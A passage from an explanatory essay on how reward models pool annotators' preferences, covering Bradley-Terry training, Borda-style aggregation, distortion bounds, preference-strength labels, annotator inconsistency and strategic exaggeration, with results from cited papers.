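With equal noise, B scores about 0.01 higher than A, although the sum of strengths favours A by 1. If Ana's noise triples while her preference stays the same, B's lead grows to 0.31.

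The sum and the average rank A and B differently because the logistic curve flattens. Ana's preference of 3 moves her probability 0.45 above one half, while Ben's and Chloe's preferences of 1 for B each move theirs 0.23 below it. Doubling the strength of Ana's preference would raise her probability only to 0.998, just enough to put A ahead. If a fourth annotator joined and also preferred B by 1, A would lose however strong Ana's preference was, because her probability can't exceed 1.

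Near zero, the curve is almost straight, with σ(t) close to ½ + t/4, so averaging probabilities is nearly the same as averaging strengths. Adding noise can therefore help if it is added for everybody. When all three annotators are 10 per cent noisier, their average probability of choosing A rises to 0.504 and A wins, as it should given the sum of strengths. With no noise, the result is a majority vote.

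More labels wouldn't solve the problem. If all three annotators preferred B by just 0.013, the pooled data would again show A winning 49.7 per cent of the time, but the sum would now favour B. Halpern and colleagues show more generally that pooled win rates can't reliably identify the response with the highest average utility, even with only two responses, unless the function that turns utility differences into probabilities is a straight line.

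### Places in a ranking

With more than two responses, a pooled reward model behaves like the voting rule Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century, in which voters rank the candidates and each candidate gets points for its place in each ranking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, define a response's Borda count as the average probability that annotators prefer it to the other responses, and prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by it. The theorem covers a fixed set of responses and assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a model that can give each response any score.

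Halpern and colleagues allow some responses to come up more often than others, as long as the developer draws both members of each pair independently from the same distribution. Their proof is short:

1. At the lowest loss, raising or lowering any one response's score slightly makes no difference.
2. This requires each response's predicted average win rate to equal its actual average win rate, which is its Borda count.
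3. A response's predicted win rate rises with its score, so the responses with higher Borda counts are those with higher scores.

They trace the equation in the second step to work on tournament results that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published in 1929.

The theorem also answers the question of what the model adds up. The Borda count of a response y is the average, over annotators, of

V<sub>i</sub>(y) = the average over responses z of σ([u<sub>i</sub>(y) − u<sub>i</sub>(z)] / τ<sub>i</sub>).

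If Ana's noise is very small, V(y) is roughly the share of responses that she ranks below y, so the model adds up positions in rankings. If her noise is large compared with her preferences, V(y) is roughly a constant plus u(y)/(4τ), so the model adds up strengths of preference measured in units of noise. Most annotators probably fall between these extremes, and one person may be closer to the first on some prompts and to the second on others.

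Adding places in rankings can go wrong even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose five annotators always choose the response they prefer:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for three annotators | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for two annotators | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average utility | 6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Average share of wins | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

X has by far the highest average utility, and it beats both Y and Z by three votes to two. But Y gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to Z. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist, and that no deterministic method of turning comparisons into scores can always recover the order of average utilities, even with unlimited data.

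Siththaranjan and colleagues' main example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Low-income students need to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme, but the high-income majority would rather read something else. Suppose 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit of utility when an answer mentions the grant and 20 per cent gain 10. Mentioning it gains 1.2 units on average, but users reject it in four comparisons out of five, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. A preferentialist would count this as a clear mistake. Siththaranjan and colleagues are more cautious about the general case, because giving more weight to extreme preferences can be dangerous when the people who hold them want something harmful.

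Average utility and the Borda count rank responses in the same order if annotators' deviations from the average utility of each response are independent across responses and have the same distribution for every response, provided that small differences between deviations are possible. These assumptions are plausible if people differ only by random variation in taste. They fail in the college example because opinions vary far more about the grant than about most other content.

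Siththaranjan and colleagues also ran a small simulation to check the theory. They numbered the responses from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, a response's utility equalled its number. From 0.8 upwards, it was either twice that number or zero, with equal chances, depending on a fact hidden from the model. Average utility therefore rises steadily from 0 to 1. But a response at 0.9 has a Borda count of about 0.5, compared with about 0.8 for one at 0.7, because the response at 0.9 comes last in half of the judgements. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

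Annotators can also gain by lying under the Borda count. In the example with X, Y and Z, the three annotators who love X could claim that Y is worse than Z. Y's average share of wins would fall from 0.7 to 0.4, and X would win with 0.6. In this case the lie helps the response with the highest average utility, but other annotators could lie in the same way to lower that response's score relative to others.

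Halpern and colleagues report that prominent projects replace the annotators' individual labels with the majority's choice before fitting the model. This amounts to the *Copeland rule*, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote. It would select X in the example, but it discards the little information about strength of preference that the pooled probabilities contain.

### When everyone agrees

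If everyone prefers one response to another, the Borda count never ranks the preferred response lower. Real reward models can rank it lower, because they calculate scores from features of the text and so can't give each response whatever score best fits the data. They use features so that they can also score responses that nobody has compared.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study models whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features. They ask for two properties:

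- Pareto optimality: if every annotator prefers one response to another, it gets a higher score.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and a weighted sum can produce it, the model's scores follow that ranking.

They prove that Bradley–Terry training can fail both, even if each annotator's ranking comes from a weighted sum of the same features and the developer sees every ranking in full. The proof covers any loss function that drops below its value at zero somewhere and is either strictly convex or both convex and never decreasing. This includes most losses that developers use.

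A small example shows how training can overrule a unanimous preference. Suppose four answers differ only in length and politeness:

| | Length | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | −0.1 |
| F | 1 | −1 |
| G | 10 | 0 |

All ten annotators like politeness, with a weight of 1. Six of them like length, with a weight of 2, and the other four dislike it just as much. The six rank the answers G, F, D, E and the four rank them D, E, F, G, so everyone prefers D to E. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all their choices gives length a weight of about 0.05 and politeness a weight of about −0.18, so it scores E, the ruder answer, above D.

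F causes this. It beats D by six to four and loses to G by six to four, so the scores that fit best put it about halfway between them. Its length alone would put it only a tenth of the way from D to G, and the model can make up the difference only by giving credit for rudeness. The unanimous choice of D over E counts against giving that credit, but D and E are so similar that it has little effect on the weights. The underlying problem is that the votes don't record strength of preference. The six annotators much prefer G to F and only slightly prefer F to D, but each preference counts as one vote.

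Majority labels don't solve this. Ge and colleagues prove that any linear rule of this kind must sometimes violate Pareto optimality if it uses only the majority's preference in each pair. Their results assume fixed features, but developers often train the features and the weights together. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) extends the failure of unanimity to richer kinds of model, according to Halpern and colleagues, and restores both axioms by reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss, according to Dong and colleagues. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes an algorithm for linear models that breaks the two axioms less often than Bradley–Terry training does. Current theory therefore shows that standard training can contradict a preference that everyone shares, but not how often this happens in large models.

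### Finer features, more cycles

Better features let the model tell more responses apart, but Dong and colleagues show that they can also make the problem worse. Suppose annotators prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two thirds of the time. To match these probabilities, the model would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, each by ln 2, or about 0.69. But the three differences must add up to zero, because each response's score is added once and subtracted once. If the developer samples the pairs equally often, the best the model can do is give all three responses the same score and predict an even split for each pair.

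A cruder model might treat the first and third responses as identical. It would get that comparison wrong too, but it would no longer face a cycle. Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's extra loss, compared with predicting every pooled probability exactly, always splits into two parts:

- Embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same.
- Agreement cost comes from squeezing inconsistent pooled preferences into single scores.

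If each new set of features distinguishes everything the last set did, the lower bound on embedding loss can only fall and the lower bound on agreement cost can only rise. This holds however the annotators differ, provided the model's predictions are no more extreme than the pooled probabilities it is trained on. Because the result is about bounds, agreement cost itself need not rise with each new set.

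Dong and colleagues ran experiments on simulated choices and on real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. As they added dimensions, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose, and total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. They used small sentence encoders, so the best number for a large reward model might be very different. Both parts of the loss use the pooled probabilities as their target, which have already lost most of the information about strength, so a model with no extra loss would still put B ahead of A.

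### How much average utility can be lost?

These failures would matter less if the winning response were always nearly as good as the best one. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines a training method's *distortion* as the largest possible ratio of the highest average utility available to the average utility the method achieves. The paper assumes that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, that everyone chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model with the same consistency, β = 1/τ, and that data are unlimited. It considers one prompt at a time.

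Some loss is unavoidable. If each person makes only one comparison and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e<sup>−β</sup>) / (1 − e<sup>−β</sup>).

The same limit applies when people make several comparisons, as long as the method gives very little probability to a response that loses to every other response. Without a penalty for drifting from the original model, standard training has a distortion of at most the square of this number.

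| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion no method can avoid | Upper limit for standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More consistent annotators make the guarantee worse, because their choices lie further along the flat part of the curve. As β grows, the worst-case distortion of standard training is at least about β, twice the unavoidable minimum. Gölz and colleagues show that one method, which trains on pairwise preferences without a reward model, achieves exactly that minimum.

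The proof of the lower limit uses a minority with strong preferences. Suppose β is 5 and about 2.5 per cent of people get a utility of 1 from one special response and 0 from all the others. Everyone else gets 0 from the special response and 0.01 from each of the others. Every response, including the special one, then wins half of its comparisons, so nothing in the pooled data distinguishes the special response. But its average utility is about 0.025, compared with about 0.01 for each of the others.

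The ratio of the averages depends on where zero is. Adding 1 to all the utilities in this example would lower it from 2.5 to about 1.015 without changing anyone's choices. Since preferences alone don't fix a zero, a preferentialist should treat the distortion numbers as facts about a particular scale. The shared value of β is also a substantial assumption, because it means the noise in everyone's choices has the same size on a common scale of utility. The theorems show what pooled choices lose if strengths of preference are comparable across people, but they give no reason to believe that strengths are comparable.

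### Who labels what

Annotators rarely supply equal numbers of labels. If w<sub>i</sub> is the share of labels that person i contributes, training on A and B fits Σ w<sub>i</sub>P<sub>i</sub>, where P<sub>i</sub> is her probability of choosing A. In the example with equal noise, A wins if Ana supplies 34 of every 100 labels instead of a third of them. With her noise tripled, she would have to supply more than half. The number of labels she has time for therefore affects the result as the strength of her preference does, although it has nothing to do with how much she cares.

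An annotator's influence also depends on which prompts she labels. Suppose Ana and Ben agree about arithmetic but disagree about politics, and each makes 100 comparisons. If Ana labels 80 political prompts and 20 arithmetic ones, and Ben does the reverse, Ana provides 80% of the political labels. Ben's extra arithmetic labels don't make up for this, because Ana would have given the same answers. Giving every annotator the same quota therefore doesn't ensure that they have equal weight where they disagree.

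The result can also depend on which responses are compared. Suppose the developer adds response C from the earlier example, which Ana finds as bad as B and which Ben and Chloe loathe. With equal noise and each pair compared equally often, A beats C in 98 per cent of choices and B beats C in 83 per cent. A's average win rate is 0.74 and B's 0.67, so A gets the higher score, as it did when everyone had the same range. The fitted scores imply that people choose A over B 56 per cent of the time, though the actual figure is still 49.7 per cent. If nearly all comparisons were between A and B, B would stay ahead.

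Near-copies cause a similar problem, because each copy of C adds more comparisons with C. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses in crowded regions. The correction's guarantee requires win rates to change smoothly between similar responses, and the developer still has to decide which responses count as similar.

The worst results occur when the comparisons involve responses that the language model hardly ever produces. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, β is 5 and 97.5 per cent of people value C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0, while the rest value B at 1 and the others at 0. Nearly every comparison includes C, which usually wins. B beats C slightly more often than A does, because B's few supporters choose it almost every time, so B gets a higher score than A. If the original model almost never produces C, and the penalty for drift keeps it that way,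 training will favour B. A's average utility is 0.195 and B's is 0.025, so the loss is nearly eightfold, which exceeds the upper limit of 6.42 that applies without the penalty. In constructions like this, the loss grows exponentially with β. If the developer picks the two members of a pair together instead of independently, the loss has no upper limit.

Gölz and colleagues point out that the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena has the same weakness. It fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' choices between chatbots, and shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often than others.

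### Scores on contested examples

Theory predicts that a reward model will compromise where annotators disagree, and Siththaranjan and colleagues measured one such compromise. They used a dataset in which annotators chose the more helpful response for half of the labels and the less harmful response for the other half. They then tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

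| Labels used for training | Jailbreaks where the harmful response scored higher | Accuracy in judging helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model was almost as accurate on helpfulness as the first model, but it still scored the harmful response higher a quarter of the time. This balance came from the mix of labels, and nobody had decided that it was the right one. A different mix would presumably have produced a different balance.

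When annotators split evenly, a model that fitted their pooled choices would give the two responses nearly equal scores. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models do this, using the individual labels behind two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, with four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39 per cent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of the HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out cases where everyone's preference was slight or absent. Annotators on both sides had a significant preference in 11 per cent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

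Zhang and colleagues sorted samples of the disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Length contributed to 38 per cent of the MultiPref cases and 44 per cent of the HelpSteer2 cases, and unclear prompts to about a fifth of both. Errors in the responses contributed to 14 and 24 per cent respectively. Little of the disagreement looked like carelessness. If most of it comes from taste or from different readings of the prompt, it is a mistake to treat the minority's labels as noise around a shared opinion.

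Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 new examples from each dataset. One model learned to predict the HelpSteer2 annotators' combined ratings on a five-point scale. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 when no annotator opposed the majority's choice, 1.22 when annotators disagreed, and 1.34 when there were significant preferences on both sides. The average difference was therefore larger for strong disagreements than for all disagreements, and nearly as large as when annotators agreed.

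That model was trained on ratings, but Zhang and colleagues report that Bradley–Terry models also failed to distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones, even when trained on every annotator's label. On MultiPref pairs that most annotators called a tie, the Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 0.66, compared with 0.79 on pairs where annotators agreed on a winner. Training on all the labels lowered these averages to 0.58 and 0.67. The averages can't fall below one half, because they only count the higher-scored response in each pair, and they would be above one half even if the scores were random.

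Zhang and colleagues also tested two larger reward models on MultiPref, with 27 and 70 billion parameters. The smaller one, a Bradley–Terry model, gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 0.76 on pairs that most annotators called a tie and 0.84 on pairs where they agreed on a winner, so greater size hadn't removed the problem. Newer models may identify contested prompts better, but each pair had at most five labels, so a model of any size has to use similar prompts to learn which ones divide people. Majority labels make this harder because they are the same for a three-to-two split and a unanimous vote.

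## Does asking annotators how strongly they prefer solve the problem?

Pooled choices reveal little about how much anyone cares, so a developer might ask annotators how strongly they prefer one option to another. Ana could report that she prefers A by 3, Ben and Chloe could each report that they prefer B by 1, and the developer would have numbers to add. Several projects have collected reports like these, mostly as labels such as "slightly better" and in one case as amounts of money.

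### Margins, weights and differences

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta asked annotators to choose the better of two responses and then mark it as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. Write d for the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. The usual Bradley–Terry loss is −ln σ(d). Meta used

−ln σ(d − m),

where the margin m is larger for stronger preferences. One set of margins that Meta tried was 3, 2, 1 and 0, according to Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. If the chosen response leads by 1, the loss is 0.31 for a negligible preference and 2.13 for a significant one, so training pushes much harder to widen the second gap.

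Meta found that the margin made its helpfulness model more accurate, especially when the two responses were far apart. But Meta dropped the margin a year later. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that the improvement shrank as the amount of data grew.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, moved the number outside the logarithm:

−m ln σ(d).

Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", so one "much better" comparison counts as much as three identical "slightly better" ones. They trained reward models with all three losses on the same data and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a model scores the better of two responses higher. The weighted loss scored 92.7, and the other two both scored 91.5. When training started from a model that could already predict helpfulness ratings, the weighted loss scored 93.7,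 the margin loss 93.0 and the usual loss 92.7.

Other developers have since used weights of different sizes. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a version with weights of 1, 3 and 10, modelled on a project in which GPT-4o, rather than people, judged the strengths. Afsharrad and colleagues object that nobody has derived such numbers from an account of how people choose labels. In their own model, an annotator picks "significantly better" when the difference in score, plus some noise, passes a threshold, and training fits the thresholds along with the scores. These models predict the annotator's label to within one step about 85 per cent of the time. According to Lambert, most developers still ignore strength.

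The most direct method is to ask for a number w and fit the difference in score to it, by minimising

(d − w)².

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, use this loss with amounts of money.

These losses treat conflicts between people very differently. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each compare A with B once and report their true strengths. With d now standing for A's score minus B's, training gives:

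| Loss | What training minimises | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | −ln σ(d) − 2 ln σ(−d) | −0.69 |
| Margin | −ln σ(d − 3) − 2 ln σ(−d − 1) | −1.03 |
| Weighted | −3 ln σ(d) − 2 ln σ(−d) | +0.41 |
| Squared difference | (d − 3)² + 2(d + 1)² | +0.33 |

The margin increases B's lead, even though Ana, who prefers A, has the largest margin. However large the margin, one comparison's pull on the score can't exceed 1. When the scores are level, Ana's comparison pulls toward A with 0.95, and Ben's and Chloe's each pull toward B with 0.73. Their combined pull of 1.46 is more than the limit of 1 on Ana's, so A would lose even if her margin were a thousand.

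If comparisons are weighted by reported strength, A wins whenever the total strength in its favour is larger than the total against it. Fitting the difference in reward to the reported strengths gives the average of the three reports, which is a third of the preferentialist's sum. Fitting the difference also avoids the cycles that can appear in pooled choices, because each person's differences add up to zero around a cycle of responses, and so do the averages as long as everybody compares every pair.

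But Wang and colleagues would not have trained on this example. For each pair, they kept the three most similar labels and averaged them, and they dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart. Ana's 3 for A and Ben's 1 for B are four points apart. They also dropped pairs whose average rounded to zero, which were 22 per cent of the total. These steps raised agreement between annotators from 0.49 to 0.88, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement.

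Zhang and colleagues found that disagreement between annotators mostly isn't error, which weakens the case for dropping the pairs they disagree on. For a preferentialist, those are the pairs where strength matters most. The better RewardBench scores therefore show that strength labels help a model learn what annotators agree on, but not that the weights settle conflicts correctly.

### A medical error and two small improvements

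Whitfill and Slocum argue that developers need to know how strong preferences are, even when only one person's preferences count. In their example, model A fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and model B gives slightly better answers on two others. B wins two of the three comparisons. But if fixing the error is worth 100 and each small improvement is worth 0.2, A is better by 99.6 overall.

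They prove that no algorithm which sees only comparisons between responses to the same prompt can always select the best model. The proof imagines two possible developers:

1. Take two models that differ on two prompts. The first model is better on one prompt and the second is better on the other.
2. Both developers agree about which response is better on each prompt. They disagree about which prompt matters more, so they prefer different models.
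3. Their comparisons are identical, so the algorithm receives the same data from each of them.
4. The algorithm therefore picks the same model for both, and one of them gets the wrong one.

More data of the same kind wouldn't help, and measuring how consistently people choose wouldn't either, because they would reject both a spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice almost every time.

However, the theorem doesn't show that developers need numbers. Asking "which of these two fixes matters more?" also yields a ranking, and the answers would distinguish the two developers. Asking which whole model they prefer would do so too, though Whitfill and Slocum think an annotator could need weeks to decide. The usual data lack any comparison between prompts, and prices are one way to get it.

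Whitfill and Slocum hired five annotators, who gave more than 25,000 judgements of how much they would pay to get the better of two responses, though nobody actually paid. Some judgements used a different unit, in which a reference improvement counted as 1. Annotators reported that naming an amount made each comparison take 6 to 10 per cent longer. One annotator valued a proper answer about data structures at 6.34 when the alternative was a spreadsheet error message. A slightly more formal explanation of "nuclear family" was worth only 0.13.

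They compared two ways of training a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses only which response the annotator preferred. Their own method, CDPO, fits the reported amounts. On new examples, CDPO's squared error in predicting the amounts was 55.92 per cent lower than DPO's.

They take this as evidence that the amounts contain information that ordinary comparisons lack. That is probably right, but the size of the improvement is hard to interpret because only CDPO had learned to predict amounts. A method that minimises squared error also learns to avoid extreme predictions, which would lower its error even if the amounts were mostly noise.

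The most informative experiment used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that annotators could say which model they preferred overall. Annotators liked the model CDPO picked at least as much as the other in 90.3 per cent of 401 cases, compared with 83.3 per cent for DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, annotators liked CDPO's pick at least as much 92 per cent of the time, and DPO's 33 per cent. This suggests that people's prices predict how they trade one improvement off against another. The result may somewhat overstate CDPO's advantage, because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several designs and expanded one that looked promising.

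In a second experiment, an existing reward model stood in for the annotators. CDPO raised the average reward by 50 per cent more than DPO did, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. A third experiment trained a model with seven billion parameters on the real amounts:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the response the annotator preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
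| The same, weighted by the amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| The same, improvements in substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, improvements in style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO was about as accurate as DPO overall, but it did better on improvements that mattered more and worse on style. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, the methods scored within half a percentage point of each other. CDPO's advantage also depended heavily on the training penalty for drifting from the original model. With a much weaker penalty, its accuracy weighted by amount was 75.6 per cent, compared with 47.2 per cent for DPO.

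### Whose preference is it?

In a footnote, Whitfill and Slocum say that they are optimising only the developer's preference, so they don't have to combine preferences across people. On this reading, all five annotators are measuring the same thing, the developer's preference. But the annotators' instructions were to give the most they themselves would be happy to spend, and did not mention the developer.

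The five sets of amounts also needed a common scale. Whitfill and Slocum divided each annotator's amounts by the standard deviation of that annotator's amounts. They justify this with a theorem that two sets of scores, r and r′, represent the same preference between models exactly when

r′(x, y) = a·r(x, y) + b(x)

for every prompt x and response y, where a is positive. The constant b can differ between prompts, but a has to be the same for all of them. The theorem therefore allows a developer to divide all her own numbers by 10. It doesn't allow her to divide Ana's numbers by 10 and Ben's by 2, because Ana and Ben labelled different prompts, and this would change how much one prompt counts relative to another.

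Dividing Ana's and Ben's numbers by different constants is harmless if they are measuring the same preference in different units. Suppose three improvements are worth 1, 2 and 9 to the developer. Ana reports $2, $4 and $18, and Ben reports $1, $2 and $9. Dividing each set of numbers by its own standard deviation makes the two sets identical.

But each training example had only one annotator. If Ana happened to get medical prompts worth 50, 100 and 150, and Ben got style questions worth 1, 2 and 3, the same step would again make their numbers identical. A serious medical error would then count the same as a clumsy sentence, which is the mistake the amounts were supposed to prevent. Assigning thousands of prompts at random would make this unlikely, so the step is reasonable if the annotators share one preference.

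If annotators have different preferences, dividing by the standard deviation is the equal-variance rule, which removes real differences in how much they care along with differences in wealth.

Whitfill and Slocum checked for problems by plotting all the annotators' rescaled amounts together. The plot had a single peak and few extreme values, which they take as a sign that pooling worked. However, the division gives everyone the same spread, so the plot would look much the same however strong Ana's preferences were. On a small set of shared examples, the annotators' answers matched about 67 per cent of the time. The mismatches could come from differences in preference as well as from errors. The annotators also earned bonuses for matching, which gave them a reason to guess what the others would say.

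Benchmark scores can't test the step either. Suppose the developer trains one model on the rescaled amounts and another with Ana's amounts doubled, and the second wins more often on Arena-Hard. Arena-Hard uses a language model as its judge, so the result would show that the judge's taste is closer to Ana's than to Ben's, not that Ana's preferences are twice as strong as the first scale implied. If the aim is to serve the developer, she could price a few hundred examples herself and see which scaling best predicts her prices. A sum across people has no similar check, because no one person's prices are the standard for everyone else's.

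### Three ratings for one greeting

Even honest annotators can mean different things by the same rating. *DHP Benchmark* (2024) argues, drawing on survey research, that equally professional annotators may score the same items differently because of their age, gender, personality or culture. Researchers call these scoring habits *response styles*. If Ana writes "much better" whenever she has a clear favourite, and Ben writes it only when the other response is terrible, the weighted loss gives Ana extra influence because of how she uses the words.

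The thresholds that Afsharrad and colleagues learn from data don't correct for this, because all annotators share them. Giving each annotator separate thresholds doesn't solve the problem either if annotators also have separate utilities. Doubling Ana's utilities, thresholds and noise together leaves all her labels unchanged, so a developer can't infer her unit from them.

Having many people judge the same pairs would help identify response styles. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports 25 judgements of each of 500 pairs of responses, marked as strong or weak preferences, and annotators often disagreed about which response was better. With data like these, a developer can see who reports strong preferences most often, but she still can't tell whether that person cares more or just uses the word "strong" more freely.

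The range of a scale can matter too. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), people scored the same items by the same criteria from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, in sessions about a week or more apart. Their scores agreed best with language models' scores on the 0 to 5 scale. The order in which people see things may also affect their answers. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that annotators are subject to priming, and Wang and colleagues' annotators preferred the second response in 41.6 per cent of pairs and the first in 36.5 per cent, though Wang and colleagues note that the second responses may simply have been better. It would be surprising if order had no effect on prices, but neither finding shows that the first price someone names pulls her later prices towards it.

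People don't always agree with themselves, either. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their judgements after three days and preferred the same response in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. "Slightly better" judgements were inconsistent enough that the researchers tested their models only on "much better" ones. The sample is tiny, but the result fits Meta's 2023 finding that annotators agree with each other more when one response is much better.

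Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, think the trouble goes deeper than noisy measurement. They argue that some annotation answers don't reflect a preference at all, and that developers should check this before deciding how to combine the answers. They distinguish several cases:

- A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to give one.
- A *constructed preference* is one that a person puts together on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind.
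- A *measurement artefact* comes from a fault in the task, such as an annotator misreading it.
- A *genuine preference* stays fairly stable across time and wording.

Ghafouri and colleagues give two examples from PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses. One annotator saw the same reply to "Hello" three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. They call the first case a non-attitude, because a routine greeting gives people nothing to have a preference about. They call the second a constructed preference, because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

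Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings that the same annotator gave to very similar items, and counted a difference of at least 15 points out of 100 as inconsistent. By this standard, 20 per cent of the pairs in PRISM and 36 per cent in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, were inconsistent. The PluriHarms figure probably overstates the problem because some of its pairs differed in meaning. Among the pairs they judged equivalent, 17 per cent of ratings differed by more than 30 points, and 71 per cent differed by 15 or less. One annotator gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded version.

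Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 inconsistent ratings of identical items in PRISM. They classed 57 per cent as non-attitudes, 32 per cent as constructed preferences and 9 per cent as artefacts, leaving one case of a genuine but unsettled preference. These classes depend on the researchers' own view of what people could have preferences about. The percentages cover only answers that had already failed the consistency test, so they don't show that most annotation is meaningless. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons between a clearly good response and a clearly bad one reflect stable preferences.

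Ghafouri and colleagues argue that collecting more labels wouldn't cancel out the errors in PluriHarms, because the errors weren't random. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The choice of annotators therefore matters, but the consistent ones aren't necessarily right. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so part of the pattern could be a response style. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce better reward models.

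A preferentialist can accept some inconsistency. If Ana prefers A in three quarters of the contexts where she considers it, we might say she weakly prefers A. Ghafouri and colleagues think this is often a reasonable way to treat constructed preferences. It makes less sense for the greeting, where the average of 10, 50 and 100 is 53 but nothing suggests that 53 describes anything the annotator wants.

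Even if each annotator rates consistently, adding their scores may combine answers to different questions. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. The developer could fix this with clearer instructions, but the more precisely she tells annotators what to value, the less their answers depend on their own preferences.

### Ben doubles his number

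So far, everyone has been trying to tell the truth. But A leads by only 1, so Ben can create a tie by reporting that he prefers B by 2, or make B win by reporting any larger number. Ana could respond by reporting 6, and Ben could then report 10.

Annotators can exaggerate even when they don't report strengths. In the pooled Bradley–Terry example, Ben chose B about 73 per cent of the time. If he feigns certainty and always chooses B, the share of labels for A falls from 49.7 to 40.7 per cent. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves a general version of this result for a model of pooled training in which annotators' choices are somewhat noisy. An annotator always gains by acting as though all her preferences were stronger, and however much she exaggerates, exaggerating more would help her more. Ordinary comparisons do limit Ben's influence,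 because the most he can do is choose B every time, but there is no such limit if he can report any number he likes.

A scale with a highest label again limits how much each person's preference can count, but it also gives everyone a reason to choose that label. If Ana, Ben and Chloe all report the maximum of 3, B wins by 3 points, and B would also win a majority vote.

Dividing by the standard deviation stops Ben from gaining by doubling all his numbers, but he can still gain by understating his other preferences. Suppose he makes four comparisons, each with a strength of 1, and prefers the first response in two of them and the second in the other two. His standard deviation is 1. If he keeps his report on A and B but claims to be indifferent in the other three comparisons, the standard deviation falls to 0.43, and his preference for B counts as 2.3 instead of 1. If Ana's and Chloe's numbers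 stay at 3 and 1, B wins.

Whether annotators would exaggerate depends on what they stand to gain. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that annotators answer strategically once they understand how the developer combines their answers. A contractor who never uses the model probably has little reason to exaggerate, and Whitfill and Slocum's bonuses rewarded agreement, not exaggeration. Users who rate a chatbot's answers about their own religion or political party have much more at stake.

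*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies how to remove the incentive to lie. A method is *strategyproof* if no annotator can do better, on average, by misreporting their preferences. The paper shows that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single annotator who disagrees with everyone else can almost completely ruin the result by claiming to care about a feature that nobody cares about.

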